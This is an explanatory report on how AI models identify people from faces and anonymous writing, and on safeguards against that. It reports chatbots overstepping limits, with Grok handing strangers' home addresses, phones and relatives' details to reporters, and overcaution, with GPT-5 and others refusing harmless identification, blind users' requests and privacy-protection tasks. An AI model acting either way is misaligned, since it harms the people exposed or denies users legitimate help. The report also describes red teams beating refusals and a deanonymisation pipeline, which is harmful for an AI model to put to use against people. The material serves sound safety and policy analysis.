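Two organisations that use the same network can compare their galleries directly, because the same photo gives both of them the same embedding. A developer could prevent this by giving each customer a different secret key that changes the embeddings.

One simple kind of key is a rotation. Let u and v be the embeddings of two photos, and let R be a table of numbers that rotates any list without changing its length. The system stores Ru and Rv instead of u and v. A rotation does not change the distance between two points, so

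‖Ru − Rv‖² = ‖u − v‖²

and searches within one system work exactly as before. Another customer has a different rotation, S. The distance between Ru and Sv says almost nothing about whether the photos show the same person. If the rotations are random and the embeddings have length 1, the squared distance will usually be close to 2, even for two copies of one photo. FaceNet's threshold for a match was about 1.1, so the systems would not match anyone across their galleries.

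Keys of this kind would make a stolen gallery less useful and stop a company from quietly matching its customers' embeddings against a data broker's. But like other ways of scrambling templates, they would do little against anyone who has the photographs, as Clearview and governments do. The key's owner could still search for anyone, so a police force could still misuse its own gallery.

Keys also work only if they stay secret. A user who downloads the network can leave out the rotation, and someone who has enough embeddings of the same faces with and without it can work out the key. The safeguard therefore protects stored data better than it prevents identification, and it suits a device like a phone, where the owner never needs to export embeddings and the hardware can protect the key.

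### Arguing that the safeguards are enough

A developer that relies on these methods has to show that they work well enough. Engineers in other fields do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary company that hosts an AI assistant capable of helping a novice cause large-scale harm.

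The company has to show that its assistant does not raise a class of risk above a stated level. It makes three supporting claims:

- The assistant could raise this risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- With the safeguards in place, the risk from that route stays below the stated level.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

To support the claim about the safeguards, experts write a representative set of harmful requests. The company then pays a red team, people who act as attackers, to get them answered despite refusals, classifiers and account bans. It records how long this takes and uses a formula to convert the delay into risk. In simplified form, the harm that the assistant adds each year is

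U = a × D × ∫ [p_post(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The chance of success after time t is p_post(t) with the protected assistant and p_none(t) with no assistant. The integral averages the difference between these two chances over all attackers.

Safeguards lower p_post by delaying attackers. Suppose an attacker needs 10 days with an unprotected assistant and would spend another 20 days getting past the safeguards. The chance of success after 30 days with the protected assistant is then the same as after 10 days with the unprotected one. If most attackers give up after two weeks, most of the added risk disappears.

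Clymer and colleagues also plan for the possibility that the safeguards fail. In their proposal, the company keeps testing the safeguards after release and allows itself one month to fix a problem. In their example simulation, once a method that defeats every safeguard appears, risk takes three months to pass the stated level, so one month is fast enough.

They do not discuss identifying people, but they warn that this kind of case is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm. Identifying a face may take one request, so an account ban after repeated suspicious requests, or a repair a month later, would come too late for the victim.

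The claim about a single route to harm is also hard to defend, because a name can lead to stalking, blackmail or deportation. Experts could write representative requests, but many would be identical to harmless ones. If the safeguards let such a request through, the red team spends no time evading them, and p_post equals the chance of success with an unprotected assistant, so the calculated benefit of the safeguards is zero.

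The developer would also have trouble estimating the chance of success, because it depends on the attacker's gallery. The developer could assume the worst case, a complete gallery of named faces. But an attacker with such a gallery could search it with an ordinary face-matching program, so p_none would also be high and the assistant would add little. If the assistant were no better than existing tools, this would be a sound argument for release, but the argument would not depend on the safeguards. It would fail for an assistant that could find people without a ready-made gallery.

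The claim that the safeguards stay in place holds only while the developer hosts the model. Clymer and colleagues support it partly by saying that outsiders seem unlikely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. That reasoning fails for models whose weights anyone can download and alter.

The method works better for large-scale misuse of a hosted assistant. A company that wants to identify thousands of protesters has to send thousands of requests, so the developer can detect the pattern and ban the account. A red team could measure how many faces it identifies before that happens. If the assistant uses the developer's own web search, the outside data also passes through the developer's servers, where a filter can check whether the results connect a private person's face to a name. The developer can't see that connection when a customer supplies a private database and asks only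 whether two pictures match.

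## Does the power to identify people come from the model or from the data?

Weakening a model protects people only if the model supplies something a searcher could not easily get elsewhere, and closing a database protects them only if the searcher needs it. Researchers can measure how much the model and the data each contribute by changing one while keeping the other fixed. Lermen and colleagues did this for both in a study of anonymous writing. For faces, the answer has to come from several separate tests.

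### Older methods that needed only the right records

Lermen and colleagues build on research that identified people with very simple tools. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and sex together single out 87% of the US population. Some arithmetic explains why the share is so high. Suppose a postcode area has 10,000 residents, with ages spread evenly over 80 years. There are 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex, so the chance that none of a resident's 9,999 neighbours has the same combination is

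(1 − 1/58,400)^9,999 ≈ 84%

Anyone who has a list of names with those three facts can therefore use an ordinary database query to name the person in most records that contain only the facts. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues later found that knowing where someone was at four different times is enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked film ratings that Netflix had published without names to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their program scored how closely two sets of ratings agreed. It gave more weight to less popular films, because a popular film appearing in both sets is weak evidence that they came from the same person. It named a match only if the best score was high enough.

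In these cases, the power to identify people came almost entirely from the data. Each match compared two tables with the same columns, so a better program would have added little. Researchers concluded that the only effective protection was not to publish such tables. Anonymous forum accounts remained mostly safe because their posts were ordinary prose. Matching them to people took a skilled investigator many hours, so it was rarely worth doing.

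### Test accounts with known owners

Researchers can't check whether they have identified an anonymous account correctly unless they know who owns it. Lermen and colleagues solved this problem in two ways. One used Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where some users link to their LinkedIn page in their public profile. The researchers collected 987 LinkedIn profiles from such links and used a language model to remove names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the matching Hacker News accounts. They hid these accounts among those of about 89,000 active users, and the task was to find the right account for each LinkedIn profile.

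They also split Reddit users' histories in two, by community or by date, and treated the halves as different people. This gives thousands of pairs for which the correct answer is certain, but two halves of one account probably resemble each other more than a person's official and secret accounts do.

The researchers ran no tests on real pseudonymous accounts from either site. They named nobody, and they withheld the matching code, the processed data and the web agent's prompts. An ethics board at ETH Zurich approved the study. These limits protect people, but they also leave the study with little evidence about users who work hard to stay hidden.

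The results use two measures. Recall is the share of people whose account the method finds, out of all those it could have found. Precision is the share of its matches that are correct. A method can usually raise its precision by giving only its most likely matches, but this lowers its recall.

### Three methods on the same posts

The oldest method adapts the Netflix technique. It reduces each person to a checklist of 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, and looks for people who share rare ones. The embedding method uses a language model to summarise each person's posts, turns the summaries into embeddings, and picks the nearest match, much as a face search does. The last method starts with a shortlist of the nearest candidates and asks reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, to pick one or reject them all.

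| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix technique | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embeddings alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embeddings, then reasoning at low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Embeddings, then reasoning at high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the adapted Netflix technique identified about one of the 987 people, embeddings identified about 43, and high-effort reasoning identified about 445. The posts were the same each time, so the difference came from the method.

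The older technique ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, about 50 of them. But its scores did not separate these correct matches from its mistakes, so it could identify almost none of these people at high precision. Embeddings have a milder form of the same problem, and their recall drops from 26.3% to 4.4% as the required precision rises. Much of the reasoning model's advantage is its ability to judge whether a candidate fits. Extra reasoning effort made no difference at 90% precision and helped only when mistakes had to be very rare.

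A language model filled in the older technique's checklists from the Hacker News posts, which the technique could not have used otherwise. The comparison is therefore not quite one between 2008 and 2026.

The 45.1% figure is uncertain because a few confident mistakes can change it a lot. With 445 correct matches, 99% precision allows only about four wrong ones. In the part of the study that varied the number of candidates, the reasoning method found only 33.0% of people in the full pool at the same precision, still about eight times the 4.2% that embeddings found.

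### More candidates, and more to go on

Lermen and colleagues then kept each method fixed and changed the size of the pool. The table gives recall at 90% precision, with the last two rows extrapolated from the trend.

| Accounts in the pool | Embeddings alone | With high-effort reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.6% | 68.3% |
| 10,000 | 40.3% | 63.2% |
| 89,000 | 26.6% | 55.2% |
| 1 million (projected) | 12.1% | 45.1% |
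| 100 million (projected) | 0% | 27.4% |

Recall falls roughly in a straight line as the pool grows tenfold at a time. For a pool of N accounts, the fitted lines are

Recall with reasoning ≈ 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ N

Recall with embeddings alone ≈ 95.73 − 13.94 × log₁₀ N

Each tenfold increase therefore brings a drop of about 9 percentage points with reasoning and 14 without it. NIST found a similarly slow decline with face galleries. The projections are much weaker evidence than the measurements, because nobody has checked whether the lines stay straight beyond 89,000 accounts.

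Making the pool of accounts 89 times larger lowered the reasoning method's score by 13 points, while removing the reasoning step on the full pool lowered it by 29. A rule that only shrank the pool would therefore protect fewer people than taking away the better model. However, this search can't identify a person whose account isn't in the pool, whichever model it uses.

The amount each person has written matters much more than the size of the pool. The researchers tested this on 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films both in the site's main film community and in smaller ones. They tried to link what each user wrote in the two places using only the user's opinions about films.

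| Films discussed in both halves | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

The same model with the same pool was about 15 times as likely to find someone who had mentioned ten or more films in both places as someone who had mentioned one. Part of the difference may arise because people who mention ten films probably also write more about each. Most users had mentioned few films in both places, which gave even a strong reasoning model too little information to identify them.

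Models can fail in the same way on other kinds of text. In a 2024 study cited by Lermen and colleagues, Alex Nyffenegger and colleagues found that language models identified many people in Wikipedia text, but even the best struggled with anonymised court rulings. Models have improved greatly since then, but they still need some distinctive detail in the text to identify someone.

### Agents on the open web

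In the most realistic tests, the researchers gave an AI agent a summary of someone's posts and let it search the web without a list of candidates. It correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users (67%), named 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Of 25 academics on Reddit, it named 13 correctly and 5 wrongly. Of 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice, it named 9 correctly and one wrongly. The researchers think the career posts were harder because, without direct identifiers, many contained only generic talk about software.

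The researchers also tried the agent on 33 scientists from a set of 125 interviews that Anthropic had published with some details removed. They judged that it identified 9 correctly, got 2 wrong, and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. This is the study's most realistic test, because the participants were supposed to be anonymous. Its score is also the least certain, because the researchers had no list of participants to check against.

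Running the agent cost $1 to $4 per profile, for work that could take a human investigator hours. Lermen and colleagues do not think the models notice anything that a skilled investigator would miss. The information that identified these people was already public, but the expense of using it had protected them. A government or a wealthy company could already pay that for a few important targets. The new risk is mainly to people whom nobody would have paid an investigator to find.

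The Hacker News users in the tests were easy targets, since people who link to their own LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may therefore be too high for ordinary pseudonymous users. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over, because a well-calibrated method has no reason to guess wrongly more often about other people. Even if they are right, precision would still fall, as their own formula shows:

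Precision = π × T / (π × T + π × F + (1 − π) × A)

Here π is the share of people searched for who are in the pool. T is the share of those people whom the method matches to the right account, F is the share it matches to the wrong account, and A is the share of people missing from the pool for whom it still names somebody. Suppose T is 50% and both F and A are 2%. If everyone is in the pool, precision is 96%. If one person in ten is, precision falls to 71%. If one in a hundred is, it falls to 20%, and someone who acted on the matches would mostly be harassing the wrong people.

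The researchers report that their method, without its last calibration step, still finds 9% of the people it could find, at 90% precision, when only one in 10,000 is in the pool. This result is fragile because it requires A, the rate at which the method wrongly names people missing from the pool, to be about one in a million or less. The test included only 5,000 such people, so the result holds only if the method wrongly named none of them. Even with zero errors in 5,000 trials, the true rate could be about 3 in 5,000, which would put precision below 2%.

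### Faces: dedicated networks against general models

Dedicated face-matching networks came before vision-language models and are still much better at the task. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, asked 27 open models whether two pictures showed the same person, using six standard sets of 6,000 pairs. Half the pairs showed the same person, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and several models did no better.

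Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, ran a harder test with 250,000 pictures of 50,000 people. They fixed the false match rate and measured the share of true matches each model found. The table compares the best general model with the best dedicated network in each test.

| Test | General model | Dedicated network |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs judged correctly, average of six sets | 81.1% | 97.3% |
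| Pairs judged correctly, photos taken up to 30 years apart | 68.5% | 98.3% |
| True matches found, at one false match in 10,000 | 50.2% | 99.3% |
| True matches found, at one false match in 100,000 | 37.6% | 98.3% |

The general models fall furthest behind at strict settings, which a search of a large gallery needs. Larger models did not reliably do better. In the pair tests by Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, Qwen2.5-VL averaged 70.3% with 32 billion weights and 76.6% with 7 billion. A small dedicated network trained on computer-generated faces averaged 92.8%, so a developer can beat every general model in the test without a huge collection of real people's photos.

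General models are also slow at comparing faces. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) tested nine open models on 10,000 comparisons, many of which involved hundreds of pairs of pictures. Each model needed about 20 days on a high-end chip, whereas a dedicated network needs only one embedding per face. The best of the nine, which its developers had trained further on faces, had an error rate of about 5% with around 20 pictures of each person and about 29% with around four.

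*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2026) evaluates general multimodal models on matching ordinary photographs of faces with infrared and thermal ones. A dedicated face network adapted to these images beat all the general models. On thermal images, one general model did better than an unadapted face network by one measure and worse by another.

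Some evidence, though, suggests that general models can add to the power to identify people. Sony and colleagues combined the scores of a dedicated network with those of a general model. On one difficult set of pictures, this raised the share of true matches found from 72.6% to 83.3%, at a false match rate of one in a million. They suggest that general models use clues around the face, such as hair and ears, which dedicated networks mostly ignore. They also gave GPT-4o 200 pairs of photos, half of which the dedicated network had got wrong. GPT-4o was right about every pair when asked neutrally whether the people were the same, but about only 116 when told that the network had already found a match or a non-match.

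The perfect score probably overstates how well GPT-4o compares strangers. The pictures came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, which shows mostly people in the news, so the model may have recognised some of them. Still, the score shows that the abilities of the strongest models cannot be judged from tests of small open models. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel could not test commercial models because the licences of their picture sets did not allow it.

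A stronger general model would change little for someone who already has a gallery and can use a free face network. Sony and colleagues list six such networks, including FaceNet. A developer can also connect one to a chatbot. *Parametric Multimodal User Memory* (2026) does this because a dedicated network recognised faces better across large age differences, with 81% recall compared with 54% for a vision-language model's own features.

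Small general models are also good at linking documents and pictures once somebody has gathered them. In the MultiPriv tests on invented people, Sun and colleagues found that a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL scored 0.871 with 4 billion weights and 0.874 with 32 billion. At that scale, collecting the material contributes more than supplying a larger model.

### Famous faces stored in the weights

A vision-language model can name some people without any gallery because it has learned their faces from captioned pictures on the web. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) searched one large collection of training images and found text naming 45,829 people from a list of about 48,000 well-known people. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) showed that someone with several photos of a person could test very accurately whether CLIP, a model that links pictures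 to text, had been trained on pictures of that person. This means the weights retain information about individuals.

The people a model can recognise from its training are mostly very famous, and which ones varies by model. Peinl and Tischler (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Models on German Factual Data*, found that Qwen 2.5 VL could name 91% to 93% of internationally known celebrities, such as Beyoncé and Usain Bolt, but only 17% to 18% of German ones, such as the singer Helene Fischer. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), a version of InternVL3.5 recognised Barack Obama and Donald Trump in every picture but failed on all four pictures of the footballer Lionel Messi.

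Models that generate pictures from text show a similar but weaker pattern. *NAMESAKES* (2026) measured how closely the faces these models generate for 1,269 names resemble the real people. Resemblance correlated with fame, measured by Wikipedia page views, with a coefficient of 0.36 to 0.53, so fame explains only about 13% to 28% of the variation in resemblance.

Identities stored in a model can influence its answers to questions that do not ask for a name. In *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats*, Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models to estimate people's ages. Shown a picture of the actor Will Smith at 32, Gemma 3 answered 50, close to Smith's age when its training data ended. Adding heavy noise to the picture did not change the answer. The researchers also found large errors on pictures of ordinary people, and suspect the models mistook some of these people for celebrities.

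As with any gallery, the model may return someone else if the person is missing, but here the user gets no other candidates to compare.

The gallery of faces stored in the model contains few private individuals, so it matters more to people who are slightly famous, such as local politicians or streamers, who may or may not be in it. Removing a photo from the web doesn't delete a person's entry, because the model keeps what it learned.

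### Writing styles stored in the weights

The stored gallery for writing covers many more people, because many have published thousands of words under their own name. *Frontier models need only one text* (Iyyer, 2026) tested whether models could identify who wrote a single piece of writing without web access, a list of candidates or samples to compare. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews that were written for a 2020 machine learning conference and never published by its organisers. The model also identified the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year.

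A Chinese news article about the study, *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (一水, 2026), lists other models' scores on the same reviews: 48.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, 37.7% for Gemini 4 Argon, 22.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All the models were asked the same question, so the differences come entirely from the models. The scores do not show how much of the difference comes from better reasoning, because the models also trained on different data.

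According to Iyyer, accuracy depended on how much of an author's writing was in the model's training data and on how much effort the model spent reasoning. This weakens one argument in the study by Lermen and colleagues. They suspected that their models had trained on Hacker News and Reddit, but took the gains from extra reasoning as a sign that memory alone could not explain the results. If reasoning also helps a model recognise writing from memory, those gains are weak evidence of how much memory contributed. As Lermen and colleagues point out, the person identified loses their anonymity either way.

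The journalist Kelsey Piper noticed this ability months earlier. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named Piper as the author of every unpublished 150-word passage she gave it, but could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper describes giving it a film review, a kind of writing she had never published. Opus 4.7 named her. A week earlier its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had confidently named somebody else, though Piper's writing had not changed in between. Models could learn from her many published articles, so her case is weak evidence about people who rarely write in public.

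### Different answers for faces and for text

For faces, the power to identify people now comes mainly from the data, meaning the gallery of labelled photographs being searched. Free face recognition networks find more than 98% of true matches in a difficult test, and the general models that most people use are worse at the task. Restricting one developer's face network would therefore do little to limit anyone who has a gallery. The main exceptions are people famous enough for a general model to have memorised, and old or poor photographs, where a better network can still find matches that a free one would miss.

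For text, a better model can make the same public posts a new threat. In the Hacker News test, one method found one person and another found several hundred. No company holds a text equivalent of a face gallery that a regulator could order it to delete, because the material is spread across ordinary websites and part of it is already in the model's weights. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can detect such searches, since each step resembles ordinary summarising and searching.

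The data still limit what a text model can do. The film test shows that people are fairly safe if they have mentioned one film but not if they have discussed ten. People cannot easily use this to protect themselves, because the details that identify them are often the reason they post at all. They also cannot tell how much is safe to write, since that depends on models that do not exist yet. Some of the posts in these tests were years old, written when linking them would have taken an investigator days.

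## Can a model tell what its answer will be used for?

When someone asks a chatbot for a named woman's home address, the model receives the request, the earlier messages in the conversation and whatever pages its search tool returns. The company that hosts the model may have months of account history, but the model often does not receive it. The request can be worded the same way whether it comes from a lawyer who has to deliver court papers, a cousin who has lost touch or a man the woman has left. The user can explain why they want the address, but the model cannot check the explanation.

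The model receives even less information when users keep the names in a private database and ask only whether two photographs show the same person. Any consequences for that person come after the model has answered.

A request can be revealing even when its purpose is hidden. Most people who want a stranger's current home address intend to visit or write to the stranger, who may want neither. A developer can therefore train a model to refuse such requests from everyone, without guessing who is asking.

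### Chatbots with access to the same web

In December 2025 the news site Futurism tested whether Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would give out people's home addresses. Dupré reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that the reporters used short, plain prompts to ask the free web version for the addresses of 33 named people who were not public figures.

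| What Grok returned | Names, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Correct, current home address | 10 |
| Correct but outdated home address | 7 |
| Correct work address | 4 |

In about a dozen other cases, Grok returned details of the wrong people, often as lists of people with similar names. It refused outright only once. It also gave phone numbers, email addresses, and the names and addresses of relatives without being asked. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests, citing privacy.

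*Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) points out that the addresses were on the public web and that Futurism's screenshots showed a data broker as the source of at least some of them. The other companies' chatbots could search the web too, so the difference came mainly from what each developer had trained or allowed its chatbot to do. This is good evidence that a refusal can matter even when the outside data is the same for everyone. A determined person could still search the brokers' sites directly, but Dupré found Grok much more efficient because it cross-checked those crowded sites against social media profiles, workplace pages and school records.

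The test was small, and ten successes in 33 are compatible with a true rate of about 17% to 47% even if the names were a random sample. Futurism did not explain how it chose the names. It also did not say how many requests it made to the other three chatbots, so their refusal rates could be well below 100%.

Tests in 2026 gave less consistent results. In January, Sherman, a scholar in residence at the campaign group EPIC, asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide someone's home address. All four refused, but after one follow-up question Gemini and ChatGPT described the kinds of public records and companies that list addresses, and Gemini named several of the companies. Sherman never asked about a particular person, so the test shows only how the chatbots handle general questions about finding addresses. The second answers from Gemini and ChatGPT are also hard to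 fault completely, because a search engine returns the same information and a lawyer or a relative who has lost touch could have a legitimate use for it.

In May the journalist Matt Novak asked five chatbots for his own phone number. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) reports that this time ChatGPT complied, returning an old number and an old address, apparently from a public records request that Novak had sent to a US agency in 2016. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini withheld the number, though Perplexity gave out his username on the messaging app Signal. Grok refused even when Novak claimed that it was a matter of life and death, and Claude refused after he said that Matt Novak had once given him the number.

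Grok and ChatGPT had swapped roles within six months. One journalist's number is too little evidence to rank the companies, but it suggests that a refusal seen in one test may not hold in the next. The four refusals also kept the information from the person with the best claim to it. Grok refused even though it identified that Novak was asking about himself.

A chatbot can also give out a private number when nobody asks for one. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* described a Spanish engineer who received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months because Gemini Flash and ChatGPT gave his number to customers of pharmacies and other businesses. A request for a pharmacy's phone number is harmless, and the models apparently could not identify the number as a private person's. This was an error, not misuse, but a safeguard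 that looks for suspicious requests would miss it.

Larger measurements may follow. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026) mentions ongoing research by doctoral student Yael Eiger and two collaborators into how people can use chatbots to find personal information.

### How often models refuse to identify people in pictures

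Researchers have measured refusals more systematically for pictures. In the MultiPriv tests by Sun and colleagues, models linked the photos and documents of invented people. The tests covered GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini, Llama 4 and Qwen3-VL.

| Model | Refused | Right, of all tasks | Right, of tasks answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 46% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 56% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 83% | 87% |
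| Qwen3-VL | 1% | 87% | 88% |
| Llama 4 | 0% | 84% | 85% |

All five models did the task about equally well when they answered, but only the two OpenAI models refused often. Across all the models tested, refusals were most common when the task was to reason from one private fact to another or to check whether two pictures showed the same person (11%). They were rarer when the task was to match a text to a picture (4%), although that also attaches information to a person.

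GPT-5's refusals depended on factors unrelated to the user's purpose. Sun and colleagues found that it refused about 30% of the tasks at the low reasoning setting, about 50% at medium and 68% at high. It also refused more often in English than in Chinese at the low setting (35% against 24%), but less often at the medium setting (43% against 56%).

*ToolSmith*, a November 2026 study of AI agents that answer questions about images by searching the web, found similar behaviour in GPT-5, which declined to name people in photographs even when the answer was a widely published fact about a public figure. The study counted refusals as wrong answers, so on some tests GPT-5 scored below a Qwen model small enough to run on a single computer.

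*Contrastive Privacy* (2026) examined whether obscuring people in an image protects them. When asked in one experiment who was in an image of the actor Leonardo DiCaprio, Google's Gemini 3 Pro named the politician Nigel Farage and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. When asked again, it guessed other people. A confident wrong name can hurt an uninvolved person, and refusing would have avoided that risk whatever the user's purpose.

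### Refusals that follow the surface of a request

If models refused requests based on the user's intent, irrelevant changes to a request would make little difference. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this by sending models 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests from a public benchmark, each once as text alone and once with a blank image attached.

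| Model | Harmless requests refused: text only | With blank image | Harmful requests refused: text only | With blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% | 74.1% | 90.1% | 96.8% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 5.8% | 23.0% | 71.0% | 89.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% | 15.6% | 76.9% | 92.5% |

A blank image contains no information about the user's purpose, yet it raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The text-only results are more encouraging for safeguards in the model. Gemma refused 77% of the harmful requests and under 5% of the harmless ones, so wording reveals a good deal when the harm is in what the user asks for. The benchmark is less informative about identification, because "Who is this?" has the same wording in both groups.

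Other studies have found refusals that vary with chance or with the person the request is about. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) sent a GPT model the same request five times under identical conditions, asking it to alter a picture of a face, and the model sometimes refused and sometimes complied. Its refusal rates also differed between requests that mentioned gay people and requests that mentioned straight people. *VISTA* found that Qwen2-VL declined to answer questions about 51% of the Asian people and 35% of the Black people in its pictures. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that, before releasing the open model of that name, its developers tested whether it would invent lawsuits or biographical details about private people. The model refused in the great majority of cases, but the results varied widely with the language and the person's name.

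### What the developers' rules cover

Developers' published rules on naming people mostly avoid the question of how the answer will be used. In 2023, OpenAI's policy was that GPT-4 should refuse to identify people from pictures. In May 2024, the first version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, covered information about people more broadly. Models could not share private or sensitive details "even if the information is available somewhere online", but they could share generally public facts about public figures. That August, Anthropic published its standing instructions for the Claude chatbot, which required it to respond as if it were "completely face blind".

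These rules depend on the kind of information, how famous the person is, or whether a face appears in the picture. A model can check all three, at least roughly. But the rules treat a stalker the same way as a daughter looking through her late mother's photographs.

xAI relied more on its users. In late 2025, according to Dupré, the company's model card promised filters that would reject certain classes of harmful request, but it did not list stalking or requests for personal information among them. The terms of service forbade users to violate anyone's privacy. That rule gave xAI grounds to close an account, but it did not stop Grok from answering.

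According to *ToolSmith*, companies that keep their weights private were making their models refuse more requests by November 2026. People can avoid this by downloading an open model such as Qwen3-VL or Llama 4, both of which refused almost nothing in the MultiPriv tests.

### When each step looks like ordinary work

A rule about addresses or faces can work because the user asks for something sensitive. But a user can identify the author of anonymous posts without making such a request. Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies that host language models can detect and block this misuse, because the method in their study consists of summarising texts, searching for similar ones and ranking the results. Recruiters, market researchers and librarians routinely ask models to do the same things.

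One of the steps also uses an embedding model, which has no conversation in which a purpose could appear.

The researchers think that training models to refuse requests to unmask people might still provide some benefit, and that hosts could monitor how customers use their models. A refusal is most likely to help when a user hands the whole job to one AI agent, because the agent then receives the goal along with the steps. Refusing would make the misuse much less convenient, but it would not stop somebody who could build the rest of the process.

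A filter can recognise questions about viruses by their subject, but it cannot recognise requests to summarise a stranger's posts that way. A filter strict enough to catch those requests would also catch a large share of what people use language models for.

### Why most of the refused users would be innocent

A filter can be accurate and still stop mainly harmless users, because malicious requests are rare. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is malicious, that a filter catches 95% of those, and that it wrongly stops 5% of the rest. If each of a million users sends one request:

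| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Requests stopped | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
| Requests answered | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |

Of the 50,900 users whom the filter refuses, 950 are malicious, which is about 1.9%. The other 98% did nothing wrong. In general, with q for the share of malicious requests, d for the share of those that the filter catches and e for the share of harmless requests that it wrongly stops,

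malicious share of refusals = q × d / (q × d + (1 − q) × e)

Even a filter that caught all 1,000 malicious requests would raise the share of refused users who are malicious only to 2.0%. For half of the refused users to be malicious, the filter would have to cut its wrongful refusal rate from 5% to about 0.1%. Nobody has published the true share of malicious requests for identification, and it could be far from one in 1,000. At one in 100, about 16% of the refused users would be malicious.

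The filter blocks 950 malicious answers and 49,950 harmless ones, so it is worthwhile if preventing one malicious answer matters more than losing about 53 harmless ones. That is easy to accept for a private person's home address. Sherman notes that abusive people have used brokers' records for decades to stalk, assault and even murder their victims, and most honest users can find another way to get in touch. The balance is closer for photographs. The ratio of 53 to one also holds only if every refused stalker gives up. If half of them got the answer from another chatbot, as they could have from Grok in December 2025, the filter would block about 105 harmless answers for each malicious one it prevented.

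Blind people bear much of the harm from refusals. To find out who is in a picture from a friend, they have to ask the same question a stalker would, in the same words. A refusal also hurts them more than most users, because asking someone else means showing that person their private pictures.

Supplying the missing information does not always help. *MMPB* (2025) reports tests in which researchers gave GPT-4o a labelled reference picture of a person and asked whether the same person appeared in another image. The model answered "Unknown" and, when asked why, attributed the answer to its safety training. A model's account of its own workings is weak evidence, but refusing to compare two faces would fit OpenAI's rules. A blind user could get the same reply after showing the model a sister's face and asking whether she was in a group photo.

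Refusals can also block people who are trying to protect their own privacy. When *PriCBMs* had hosted models look for private content in two sets of pictures, GPT-5.5 refused 74% of the time on the first set and 65% on the second, Kimi K3 81% and 96%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash 92% and 99%. These wrongful refusal rates are far above the 5% in the illustration.

### Checking who is asking

When a model cannot work out the purpose from a request, it could get better information elsewhere. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that current safety training and filters mostly infer the user's situation from what the user writes, and anyone can make up a claim like Novak's that it was a matter of life and death. Wybitul proposes that companies rely on credentials that are harder to fake.

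In this proposal, a classifier sorts the model's answer into a risk category, such as advanced virology, and the system checks whether the user has the credentials for that category. Ordinary subjects require no credentials. High-risk subjects require a work email address from a recognised institution and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for it. An outside company verifies both. If users lack the credentials, the system refuses and tells them what they would need. If they are verified, it gives them the answer and logs it for later audit. The system still refuses clearly harmful requests from any user.

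Wybitul's high-risk categories are biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and nobody seems to have built the whole system. Applied to identification, it would suit organisations best. A missing-persons charity or a police examiner could prove an affiliation, and the log would record who had searched. But an officer with valid credentials could still look up a former partner, so the company would need evidence of a good reason for each search, such as a case number that somebody else can check.

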